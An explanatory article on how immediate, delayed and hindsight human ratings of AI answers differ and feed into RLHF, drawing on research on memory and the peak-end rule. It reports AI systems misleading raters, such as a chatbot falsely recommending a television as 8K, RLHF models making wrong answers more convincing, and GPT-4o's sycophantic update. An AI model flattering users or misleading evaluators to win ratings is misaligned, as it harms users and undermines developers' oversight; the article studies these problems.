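# Immediate, delayed and hindsight ratings of AI outputs

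## What changes between reading an answer and judging it later

Companies that build AI systems often ask people to judge answers with a thumb up or down, a score from 1 to 5, or a choice between two answers, and use these judgments to compare and train models. A person gives an immediate rating during the exchange or right after it, before acting on the answer. A delayed rating of the same answer comes hours, days or weeks later, whether or not the person has learned how things turned out. A hindsight rating comes after the person has seen real or simulated consequences of the answer. These ratings can disagree, and the central question is which of them, if any, measures whether the answer helped the person. Two training techniques with similar names, "hindsight experience replay" and "chain of hindsight", do not involve the timing of human ratings.

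### How a rating becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly or prefer. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores each one, and the developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

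The preferences usually come from comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt, a and b, and picks one. The reward model gives each answer a number R, and developers assume that the person picks a with probability

P(a over b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

When two answers have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers either one is one half. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The model can then score answers that nobody has rated. In the last step, developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates people's preferences and unlimited optimisation exploits its errors.

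This formula does not include the time of the judgment. If people choose between two answers before checking either, the reward model learns to predict those unchecked choices, and the language model learns to write answers that people would choose without checking.

Ratings from ordinary users can also enter training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the finished model. In April 2025 it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it updated GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The company suspected that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In an earlier notice,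 reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Developers now use other signals alongside human ratings to train AI models. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Another part rewards the model for solving problems whose answers a program can check. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant Claude, still describes human feedback as central to post-training, but adds that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences.

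### The shopper and the television

In an example from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a shopper, played by a language model, wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The shop offered three sets but hid their details, so the shopper had to ask the shop's chatbot. The chatbot's data listed set A at $1,860 with 8K, set B at $1,010 with no resolution stated, and set C at $1,438 with 8K. A chatbot that the researchers had trained on immediate ratings told the shopper that A and C had 8K, but then recommended B as the cheapest 8K set. The shopper chose B. In a separate experiment, people played the shopper.

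The experimenters know the facts about each set, so they can score how well a purchase served the shopper, regardless of the shopper's opinion. They call this score true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a set without the required feature scores −1. Buying a set with the feature scores the price of the cheapest qualifying set divided by the price paid. Set C therefore scores 1438/1438 = 1, and set A scores 1438/1860, or about 0.77. Set B scores −1 if it lacks 8K.

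The score counts only one feature and the price, and leaves out the pleasure of a good picture or the relief of being done with shopping. Even so, a company that runs a real chatbot rarely has anything like it. The company has ratings instead, and must decide how far each kind can substitute for such a score.

### The moments at which people rate

The shopper can react to a single message during the chat, for instance with a thumb rating beside the sentence about set B, and can judge the whole conversation when it ends. The comparison site compar:IA, one of the data sources in *Worth the Wait?* (2026), records both its visitors' reactions to messages and their final votes.

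The shopper can also rate the advice after ordering the set but before unpacking it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that tries to collect ratings after people have acted. It requests a rating after someone talks with a chatbot about a topic such as shopping or travel. If the person later opens an email, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation, BITE requests another rating. The email suggests that the person used the advice, but it doesn't prove that they did or that anything good or bad came of it.

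Once the TV is on the wall and its menu shows the resolution, the shopper can give a hindsight rating. Developers who do not want to wait can use simulated hindsight, in which a model generates plausible consequences to show the rater.

The lines between these moments are slightly blurred in practice. In Liang and colleagues' experiment with human participants, people gave their "immediate" rating after deciding whether to buy a product but before learning whether it met their requirement.

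### What can change in between

Four things can change between one moment and another: the evidence, the memory of the exchange, what the person wants, and who replies.

At the end of the chat, the shopper's only evidence about set B's resolution is what the chatbot wrote. Liang and colleagues model an immediate rating as a forecast. The shopper averages the value of the purchase over the states of the world that seem possible, weighting each by how likely it seems after the chat. Suppose the shopper is 95% sure that B has 8K. If it does, B is the cheapest qualifying set and is worth 1; if it does not, B is worth −1. The expected value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, so a high rating is reasonable. When the shopper reads "4K" on the box, the value falls to −1. A more confident chatbot could have raised the forecast further without changing the set's actual resolution.

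People do not always get new evidence about an answer. A shopper who never looks up the resolution of set B may stay content with it for years. Sharma and colleagues examined thumbs ratings of conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs because of Claude. Those conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The share was well below average for conversations in which users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, and those users often expressed regret. This fits the idea that ratings fall when people notice the harm. The evidence is indirect, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and the researchers could see only the regret that users voiced in that conversation.

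A later judgment depends on what the person can reconstruct. In interviews, Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that participants had to piece together what they had asked, which parts of the answer they had used and what had happened afterwards. BITE helped by showing them the original prompt and answer again, and they also found their browsing history a useful reminder. Without such aids, survey respondents rate whatever they remember of the exchange, and that memory is selective. Under the peak-end rule, for example, people tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its last one. Our shopper may remember that the chatbot was friendly but forget which set it recommended.

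People's preferences also change. Gebreegziabher and colleagues cite research in psychology and economics suggesting that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them, and that the timing of the question affects the result. A month after the purchase, the shopper may be short of money and want the cheapest set, whatever its resolution. Set B then looks like a good buy, although the chatbot's claim about it is still unfounded. It is hard to call this revision a correction, because one could argue that the answer should have served either what the shopper asked for in the chat or what the shopper wants now, and the rating doesn't show which.

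Asking people to rate answers repeatedly can also change the standard they apply. One BITE participant reported that the repeated surveys made them notice how readily the chatbot agreed, and that they became more critical of supportive answers. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate better judgment from changed expectations or from hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known.

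The average rating can change even if no individual changes their mind. Suppose 100 shoppers rate the chatbot at the end of the chat, and 80 give it a 5 and 20 give it a 1, for an average of 4.2. A month later, 20 of the satisfied shoppers and 15 of the dissatisfied ones answer a survey and repeat their old scores. The average is now about 3.3. This error is called non-response bias, and it arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't.

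Losses on this scale are common. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a chatbot companion service, and 439 of them (37.1%) completed a second survey about a year later. Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for the possibility that people had not dropped out at random. The gap between ratings was much shorter in BITE, but only 71 of 182 conversations received both ratings.

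Immediate ratings have a selection problem of their own. Sharma and colleagues warn that conversations with a thumbs rating differ from Claude's general traffic and may over-represent problematic conversations. Comparing thumbs ratings in the chat with later survey answers may therefore mean comparing two different self-selected groups.

### Delay and knowledge of the outcome

Elapsed time and knowledge of the outcome are easy to confuse because they tend to occur together in daily life, but either can occur without the other. The shopper might find set B's resolution on the manufacturer's website a minute after the chat, or own the set for a year without ever finding out. A rating from someone who has lived with the television for a month and checked its resolution is both a delayed rating and a hindsight rating.

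A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows how people's judgments of answers can change over time even when they don't learn of any outcome. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, one written using stored personal details about them and one without. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Strong preferences held more often (34 of 46) than slight ones (17 of 29).

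Participants saw both answers again, so they did not have to recall them, and they were not told how either had worked out. A change in what people wanted, or inconsistency in their judgments, could explain the shifts. With ten people and no same-day repeat, the test cannot show how much the three-day gap contributed. It is still a reason to be cautious about follow-up surveys, because people can change their verdict without having learned anything about the answer.

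Liang and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which people learn the outcome almost at once. Participants gave the chatbot trained on immediate ratings an average of 3.74 out of 5 before they learned whether the product met their requirement, and 2.65 afterwards. The same people gave both scores, and they had little time to forget the conversation because the whole session typically took about five minutes. Being asked twice does not seem to explain the drop either, because the average score for a chatbot trained with simulated hindsight went from 3.69 to 3.71 under the same procedure. The most likely cause is what participants learned about the product. However, the purchase was pretend, and people may react differently to a disappointing television they have paid for.

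| | Outcome unknown | Outcome known |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | A visitor to compar:IA, the site in *Worth the Wait?*, casts a final vote on a chat. | A participant in the experiment by Liang and colleagues rates the shop's chatbot again, minutes later, after learning whether the product has the required feature. |
| Late | A participant in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judges the same two answers again after three days. | A participant in the BITE study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues relies on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy, hears from a colleague that the policy no longer applies, and revises the rating. |

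Many follow-up ratings reflect both the passage of time and new information. BITE collected its second ratings an average of 44 hours after the first. By then some participants had tried the advice or checked it against other sources, while others may only have received an email on the same topic. To separate the two influences, an experimenter could ask two groups of shoppers for ratings on the same later day and tell only one group the true resolution of set B. If a survey only compares the thumbs-up at the end of the chat with a rating a month later, a lower score could come from what shoppers learned about the screen or from the time that passed.

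## What a rating given on the spot measures

An immediate rating combines a judgment of the output with a guess about its consequences, and a single score does not show how much each contributed. For example, a shopper who rates a shop's chatbot right after a chat about buying a television can judge the text on the screen, but the television has not arrived yet, so the shopper can only guess how the purchase will turn out.

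### What the rater has to go on

A reader can see at once whether an answer is fluent, friendly and in the requested format. Other qualities only seem as easy to judge. An answer may look complete because it deals with every part of the question under its own heading, but a reader who is new to the subject won't notice a missing warning. The reader can also tell how sure the chatbot sounds, but not how often it is right when it sounds that sure.

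Part of a rating given on the spot is a guess about consequences. Advice about a contract or a rash is useful if things go well for the person who follows it, but nobody has followed it yet at the time of the rating. The rater often has little to base the guess on except the answer itself.

Evaluators also save effort. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which people overlooked subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. In the paper's own pilot study, programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each piece of code they judged and avoided complicated inputs, so code that failed only on those inputs would pass.

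### How an answer can inflate the guess

Suppose a product has a 0.4 chance of suiting a buyer. The buyer gains 1 if it suits and loses 1 if it doesn't, and not buying is worth 0. A candid answer gives the buyer the true chance, so the buyer expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2 from buying, doesn't buy, and gets 0.

Another answer makes success look 90% likely. The buyer expects a gain of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and buys. But the product still succeeds only about 40% of the time, so such buyers lose an average of 0.2. If buyers rate an answer by the gain they expect, as Liang and colleagues assume in their forecast model, the inflated answer gets a rating of 0.8 and the candid one gets 0. Training on these ratings would favour the answer that leaves people worse off.

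| Chance of success the answer conveys | What the buyer does | Immediate rating | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the true chance) | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | Buys | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 90% | Buys | 0.8 | −0.2 |

If the answer conveys a chance p that the purchase will turn out well, the buyer expects 2p − 1 from buying, and buys when p is above one half. Above that point, making the answer more optimistic raises the rating, although the average result stays at −0.2.

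Pessimism has the opposite effect. Suppose the true chance is 70%. A candid answer gets a rating of 0.4, which matches what buyers end up with on average. If an answer conveys only 40%, the buyer doesn't buy and the rating is 0. Compared with a candid answer, one that undersells a good product therefore gets a lower immediate rating, while one that oversells a bad product gets a higher one.

The example assumes that buyers believe the shop's chatbot and rate only their expected gain. Real buyers may distrust it. Some would also thank it for talking them out of a bad purchase, especially if they had arrived eager to buy. Candour can then earn a good rating, but only from buyers who realise that it saved them from a bad purchase.

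### Evaluators with a few minutes per answer

Wen and colleagues tried to measure how much RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They chose two tasks with known correct answers so they could check both the models and the people who judged them. In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than most people can read in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments.

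The researchers trained models with three different rewards. For reading, one reward model imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and they trained another on votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, evaluators approved more outputs in all three cases, but the models were correct hardly more often. The last two columns below give the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

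| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, wrong answers were harder for a hurried reader to spot. Before it, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer at the start and the other at the end, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator who agreed with a wrong answer explained that the statistics in it showed it was correct. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of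 the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the errors.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not question the general point that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

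The rise after RLHF is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but the figures from before RLHF do not depend on the disputed training step. In the reading task, evaluators had three minutes with a long text and a plausible argument, and they accepted between 41% and 47% of the wrong answers. This is little better than guessing between two options, which would lead them to accept about half. The model had gotten these questions wrong twice, so they were probably harder than average.

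### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how immediate feedback can mislead the developer of a widely used product. Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in a small trial, where OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

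The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. If people like agreeable answers when they read them, training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings makes a model more agreeable, and the model then does well in a trial that counts those ratings.

Timing was only part of the problem. The expert testers also judged the model before anyone had acted on its advice, and some of them sensed that something was wrong. OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of completing the rollout, long before most of the consequences could have reached users. People who know how a model normally behaves can apparently spot, just by reading its responses, some kinds of flattery that an average of thumbs ratings hides.

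OpenAI's explanation is also not based on an experiment. The update changed several things at once, including the use of memory and fresher data, and the company's account includes no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. Even so, OpenAI said in the notice reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it would revise how it collects feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

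### Thumbs ratings and disempowerment

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published a much larger analysis of what people approve of in the moment. They examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead a person to hold false beliefs (reality distortion), make value judgments that are not really their own (value judgment distortion) or act against their values (action distortion).

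One Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest on each of the three scales as none, mild, moderate or severe. On the reality scale, for example, an assistant that leaves a small factual error uncorrected counts as mild, and one that confirms a delusion counts as severe. A user who asks "should I send this now?" shows mild action distortion potential, and one who hands over many decisions in different areas of life shows severe potential. More than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's grade, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

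Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The grades describe a risk because transcripts seldom show what the person did next. If a conversation contained signs that the distortion had occurred, such as regret or an action based on a false belief, the researchers called it "actualized".

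The analysis of ratings used a separate dataset of 563,612 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than this baseline on all three disempowerment scales. The patterns were consistent across subject areas.

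Timing may explain some of that gap. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. The flagged interactions therefore came disproportionately from months when users rated everything more generously, while the baseline covers the whole period. No month exceeded 83.7%, so this effect could account for at most about four percentage points of the gap. A cautious conclusion is that users did not rate these interactions lower, which they might have done if they had noticed a problem and minded it.

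Ratings were well below the baseline only for actualized value judgment and action distortion. Anthropic's summary describes this as a reversal of the earlier pattern, but part of the drop follows from the definition, because the markers of such distortion often include expressed regret. Some users, for instance, sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote "I regretted it instantly". A person who has just written that is likely to press thumbs-down. Someone who was glad to have sent a similar message would leave no such marker, and the researchers would probably not count the case.

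Many of these were hindsight ratings, though users gave them inside a chat. The researchers analysed the part of the conversation before the rated message, so users who had expressed regret there already knew something about the consequences when they gave a thumbs-down. Their ratings cannot show how often people who follow such advice come to regret it.

Users who had adopted false beliefs rated their conversations above average. Among about 50 such cases, the consequences included lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble, yet most users still expressed belief rather than regret. A later survey might therefore have produced the same high ratings.

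Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favors disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited such a reply, generated 32 replies to each, and used a standard Anthropic reward model to select among them. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much. In one example, a tired and hungry user with a deadline asked the assistant to "just decide for me". A reply that gave firm orders scored 0.838, and one that gave similar advice but left the decision to the user scored −0.139. The higher score for the first reply isn't obviously wrong, since both replies told the user to eat first and the user had asked for a decision.

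Developers can also train models to be less sycophantic. Anthropic later found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought Claude's guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It created artificial training conversations based on the situations where this happened most. The resulting model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance.

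### What immediate ratings do well

Developers still have good reasons to ask for ratings immediately. Clicking a rating takes almost no effort while the person is looking at the screen, so a company can gather more than half a million rated interactions this way. In the BITE study, fewer than half of the conversations received both an early and a late rating. An immediate rating can also refer to a single message. After a month, a person's rating of the advice also reflects their own decisions and a good deal of luck, so the developer cannot easily tell which output to change.

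A rating given on the spot depends little on memory, because the text is still in view. People can also compare two answers to the same question, which becomes difficult later. For example, a shopper who follows one recommendation never finds out how the other would have turned out.

Immediate ratings suit qualities that later events cannot change. A reader can tell immediately whether an explanation was clear to them, the chatbot was rude, or a summary kept to the requested length. Negative ratings are often informative for the same reason. Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence because it may mean only that the reader saw no fault.

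Code allows a partial test of whether a quick reaction is worth less than a later one. GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. The programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion within moments, and the software can record whether accepted code is still there later. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched such records with survey answers from 2,047 users. The survey had twelve statements about productivity, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers into one score.

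The share of suggestions that a programmer accepted had a correlation of 0.24 with this score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The share of accepted suggestions that remained unchanged had a much lower correlation, 0.06 after 30 seconds and 0.00 after ten minutes. Persistence measured as a share of all suggestions shown had correlations between 0.17 and 0.23, which are higher but still below 0.24. These figures also reflect the acceptance rate, because a suggestion can persist only if the programmer accepts it.

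Ziegler and colleagues had expected persistence to be the better measure, because accepting code and then deleting it wastes time. They suggest that a rough draft to rework can be as useful as a correct but obvious line. After a while, programmers also treat accepted code as part of their own program, so later edits are weak evidence about the tool. Waiting longer can make a signal worse if the later event has many causes besides the quality of the output.

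The result gives only limited support for relying on immediate reactions. With a correlation of 0.24, the acceptance rate accounts for about 6% of the variance in the survey score. The score records how productive programmers felt, so suggestions that merely looked impressive could have raised both the acceptance rate and the survey answers. An earlier experiment that Ziegler and colleagues cite found that Copilot had no measurable effect on how long participants took to finish a task, although they liked the tool. Many bugs also take longer than ten minutes to appear.

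Users in the United States also accepted more suggestions at weekends (23.5%) than during weekday working hours (21.2%), mainly because different people were at work, possibly on different projects. The tool's developer could also raise the rate without helping anyone. Ziegler and colleagues point out that cutting each suggestion in half and offering the parts one after the other would probably turn one acceptance into two.

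## How memory summarises a long exchange

Rating a long chat relies more on memory than rating a single answer. Someone who rates a thirty-message conversation when it ends must reduce half an hour of progress, boredom and irritation to one score, with most of the text out of view. In the 1990s, psychologists used short films, cold water and medical procedures to study how people summarise experiences in this way.

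### Moment utility and remembered utility

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish two measures of how good an experience is. Moment utility, which they call "instant utility", is how good or bad the experience feels at a given moment, as the person reports it then. Remembered utility is the person's judgment of the whole experience afterwards. To check whether the later judgment is accurate, they compare it with a standard called total utility:

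total utility = ∫ u(t) dt, where u(t) is the moment utility at time t.

The value of an experience is the sum of the values of its moments. For a chat with turns of equal length, this means adding up the scores of the turns.

The formula, which ranks experiences by the sum of their moments, follows from three assumptions. Adding a neutral stretch to an experience does not change its value. Improving any moment never makes the whole worse. If two experiences improve by the same amount for the same length of time, the better one stays better. Under this formula, a bad minute counts the same at the start as at the end, and extra pain can never improve an experience.

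A long walk is less pleasant after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin argue that the sum of moment utilities already includes this effect of order, because the tired walker reports a lower moment utility during the walk.

The rule also needs a zero point that means neither good nor bad, which a scale from 1 to 5 lacks. If a developer added up the scores, every extra turn would raise the total, even a terrible one scored 1. Subtracting 3 from each score would solve this, provided that users think of 3 as neutral.

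### The founding experiments

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students short plotless films, such as one of penguins diving off a glacier and a medical film of an amputation. Each film had a version of about half a minute and another about three times as long. The students moved a knob to show how they felt from second to second, and after each film they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a line.

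The most intense feeling during a film and the feeling in its last ten seconds together predicted the overall rating well, with a correlation of 0.78 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Once the researchers accounted for these two moments, the length of the film made almost no difference (0.06 and −0.02), which they called duration neglect. Students rated long unpleasant films worse than short ones, but their feelings had also become worse while they watched.

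Viewers' ratings of a film of waves on a beach departed from the summing rule. Feelings stayed positive on average throughout the long version, yet its viewers rated it 45 out of 100, while viewers of the short version rated theirs 51. Only about 16 students saw each version, so this comparison is weak evidence.

In a second experiment, 96 students ranked the films at the end of the session. Half knew about the ranking beforehand and could judge each film as they watched, while the others had to rely on memory. For unpleasant films, the correlation between length and ranking was 0.24 in the first group and 0.12 in the second, so length seems to matter even less when people judge from memory.

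In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested whether such memories also affect choices. Their 32 participants, all male students, each held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by about one degree but stayed unpleasant. Half did the long trial first. The researchers then asked all the participants which trial they wanted to repeat.

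Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one and more. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell clearly as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. Forgetting explains the preference for the long trial only in part, because 17 of the 32 correctly said that it had lasted longer.

People make a similar mistake about experiences they never had. In an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, participants read a series of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the longer series is the shorter one plus five more minutes of discomfort. A paid rater who reads the transcript of somebody else's chat may therefore also give too much weight to its ending.

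Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) asked 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, a procedure that breaks up kidney stones, to rate their pain every minute. An hour after the procedure, the patients rated the total pain. According to a summary by Shadmehr (2013), this later rating had a correlation of about 0.6 with the worst pain, 0.4 with the pain at the end, and 0.67 with the two combined. The colonoscopies lasted between 4 and 67 minutes, but their length had a correlation of only 0.03 with the ratings of total pain.

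Some patients rated the procedure again later. Their early and late ratings correlated at 0.77 after six months for colonoscopy and 0.54 after a year for lithotripsy. The worst and final pain still predicted the late ratings about as well as they had predicted the early ones. Patients therefore largely kept the summary they had formed within an hour.

These hospital results are only correlations, so a later trial changed the ending. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. On a scale from 0 to 10, pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 with the added period and 2.5 without it. Patients rated their total discomfort at 4.4 with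 the added period and 4.9 without it, so the milder ending lowered remembered discomfort by about a tenth.

Over the next five years or so, 53% of the patients with the milder ending returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. After the researchers adjusted for medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher with the milder ending, but the plausible range was 2% to 96%. The trial shows that a better ending can improve a memory, but it is much weaker evidence that the better memory changes what people do years later.

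### How far the rule holds

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from earlier research. The average of peak and end correlated at about 0.58 with people's overall evaluations, so it accounted for roughly a third of the variation in those evaluations. An experience's beginning, least intense moment, trend and length all predicted evaluations less well.

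However, the plain average of all moments predicted later ratings about as well as the average of peak and end. In the colonoscopy trial, average pain correlated more strongly with the later rating (0.56) than the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33) did. An experience with a very bad peak usually has a bad average too, so the measures tend to agree. A single score at the end of a chat can therefore still be a good guide to the quality of the average turn. It is most likely to mislead when the ending or the most intense moment is unlike the rest.

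The rule also works better for some experiences than for others. Morewedge and colleagues (2009) found that people take length into account when they judge something familiar, such as a ringing telephone or their regular commute. Regular users of a chatbot know roughly how long it takes to draft a letter, so they may well give a lower rating to a chat that drags on. Mah and Bernstein (2019) concluded that the rule has little or no effect on judgments of small, simple positive experiences, which may include a quick and successful request for a recipe.

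Long experiences can be too varied for the peak-end rule. Ratings of a whole day do not seem to follow it, and in one study the most memorable 24 hours of a holiday predicted remembered happiness better than its peak or its end. Expectations also matter. At a pizza buffet, the last and best slices predicted the overall ratings of diners who had paid $4, while the first slice mattered more for those who had paid $8. Someone who has just bought an expensive chatbot subscription could likewise judge it by its first answer.

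Across four samples totalling 1,889 people who reported their feelings during everyday life, peaks and endings had a disproportionate influence on later judgments, but the influence depended on whether people were asked a general or a specific question. Survey designers may therefore be able to reduce this influence by changing the question.

### Feelings that fade

Even a good summary can change after people have formed it. The unpleasant feelings attached to memories tend to fade faster than the pleasant ones, which is called the fading affect bias. In ratings that Ritchie and colleagues (2009) collected of 1,200 events from people's own lives, the feeling had weakened for 51% of the unpleasant events and 37% of the pleasant ones. This bias is smaller or absent in people with depressive symptoms.

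This bias affects how people remember feeling more than what they remember happening. A lawyer may remember for years that a chatbot invented a court case, long after the anger has gone. The lawyer's satisfaction rating for the chat could therefore rise over time without any new evidence. A rating of the chatbot's accuracy should be less affected. Ratings do not always improve with time, however. The lithotripsy patients rated their pain 15% higher after a year than after an hour.

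Rosy retrospection is the broader claim that people remember the past as better than it was. Mitchell and colleagues (1997) questioned people before, during and after vacations, and most rated the trip more favourably afterwards than during it. Parkinson (1995) had 30 employed adults report their mood every two hours. At the end of the day, they remembered their positive feelings as stronger than they had reported, but not their negative feelings.

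Wirtz and colleagues (2003), however, found that 41 vacationers afterwards overestimated both their pleasant and their unpleasant feelings. In a later experiment with 179 adults, extraverts tended to exaggerate good feelings and neurotic people bad ones, and the distortion did not grow over one or two months. At about age 12, Swiss children remembered their school week as better than they had reported at the time, but at about 15 they remembered it as worse. Most of these samples were small, but the direction of the error seems to depend on who is remembering, so developers cannot correct late ratings by subtracting a fixed amount to offset nostalgia.

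### Two chats with opposite rankings

Suppose a user has two chats of five turns each and scores every turn from 1 to 5.

| | Turn scores | Mean | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 2 | 3.6 | (4 + 2) / 2 = 3 |
| Chat B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.2 | (4 + 4) / 2 = 4 |

Chat A was better on four of the five turns and has the higher mean. But a user who judges each chat by its peak and its end will rate chat B higher.

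The example uses the highest score as the peak. If the peak is instead the most intense moment, and in chat A that was the disappointing last turn, then chat A's peak and end are both 2 and it falls even further behind. The founding experiments offer little guidance on which definition to use, because none of their films, trials or procedures mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments.

The user may be right to prefer chat B. If the user was trying to fix a program, the 2 at the end of chat A may mean that the program still crashes, in which case the four pleasant turns before it were worth very little. People often leave a chat when they have what they came for or when they give up, so the last turn can show whether the chat succeeded. The patients and the students with their hands in cold water were not trying to accomplish anything, and they couldn't learn from the ending whether the earlier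 minutes had been worthwhile.

Some experiments come closer to an exchange with a chatbot. Carmon and Kahneman had people wait in a simulated queue on a computer. Participants who had been dissatisfied for most of the wait still described it as satisfying if the queue sped up at the end. Liu and colleagues found that people's satisfaction with a whole web search session was most closely related to their satisfaction with its last query.

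Fredrickson had participants talk with a new acquaintance in three 30-minute sessions and then give their overall impression of the relationship, as she and Kahneman describe in their article on the films. This impression closely matched how participants had felt during the last conversation if they believed the contact was over, but the match disappeared if they expected to meet the person again. By analogy, a chatbot's last message might strongly affect a user's overall impression after a one-off request, but much less if the user plans to continue the next day.

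These experiments did not involve AI chatbots, so they cannot show how much the last turn of a chatbot conversation matters. A direct test would have the same users score each turn and the whole conversation, and check whether the last turn's score predicts the overall score better than the other turns' scores do. The comparison site compar:IA already collects both kinds of judgment, although some users react to only some messages, which leaves gaps in the data.

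### What a pleasant last turn is worth in training

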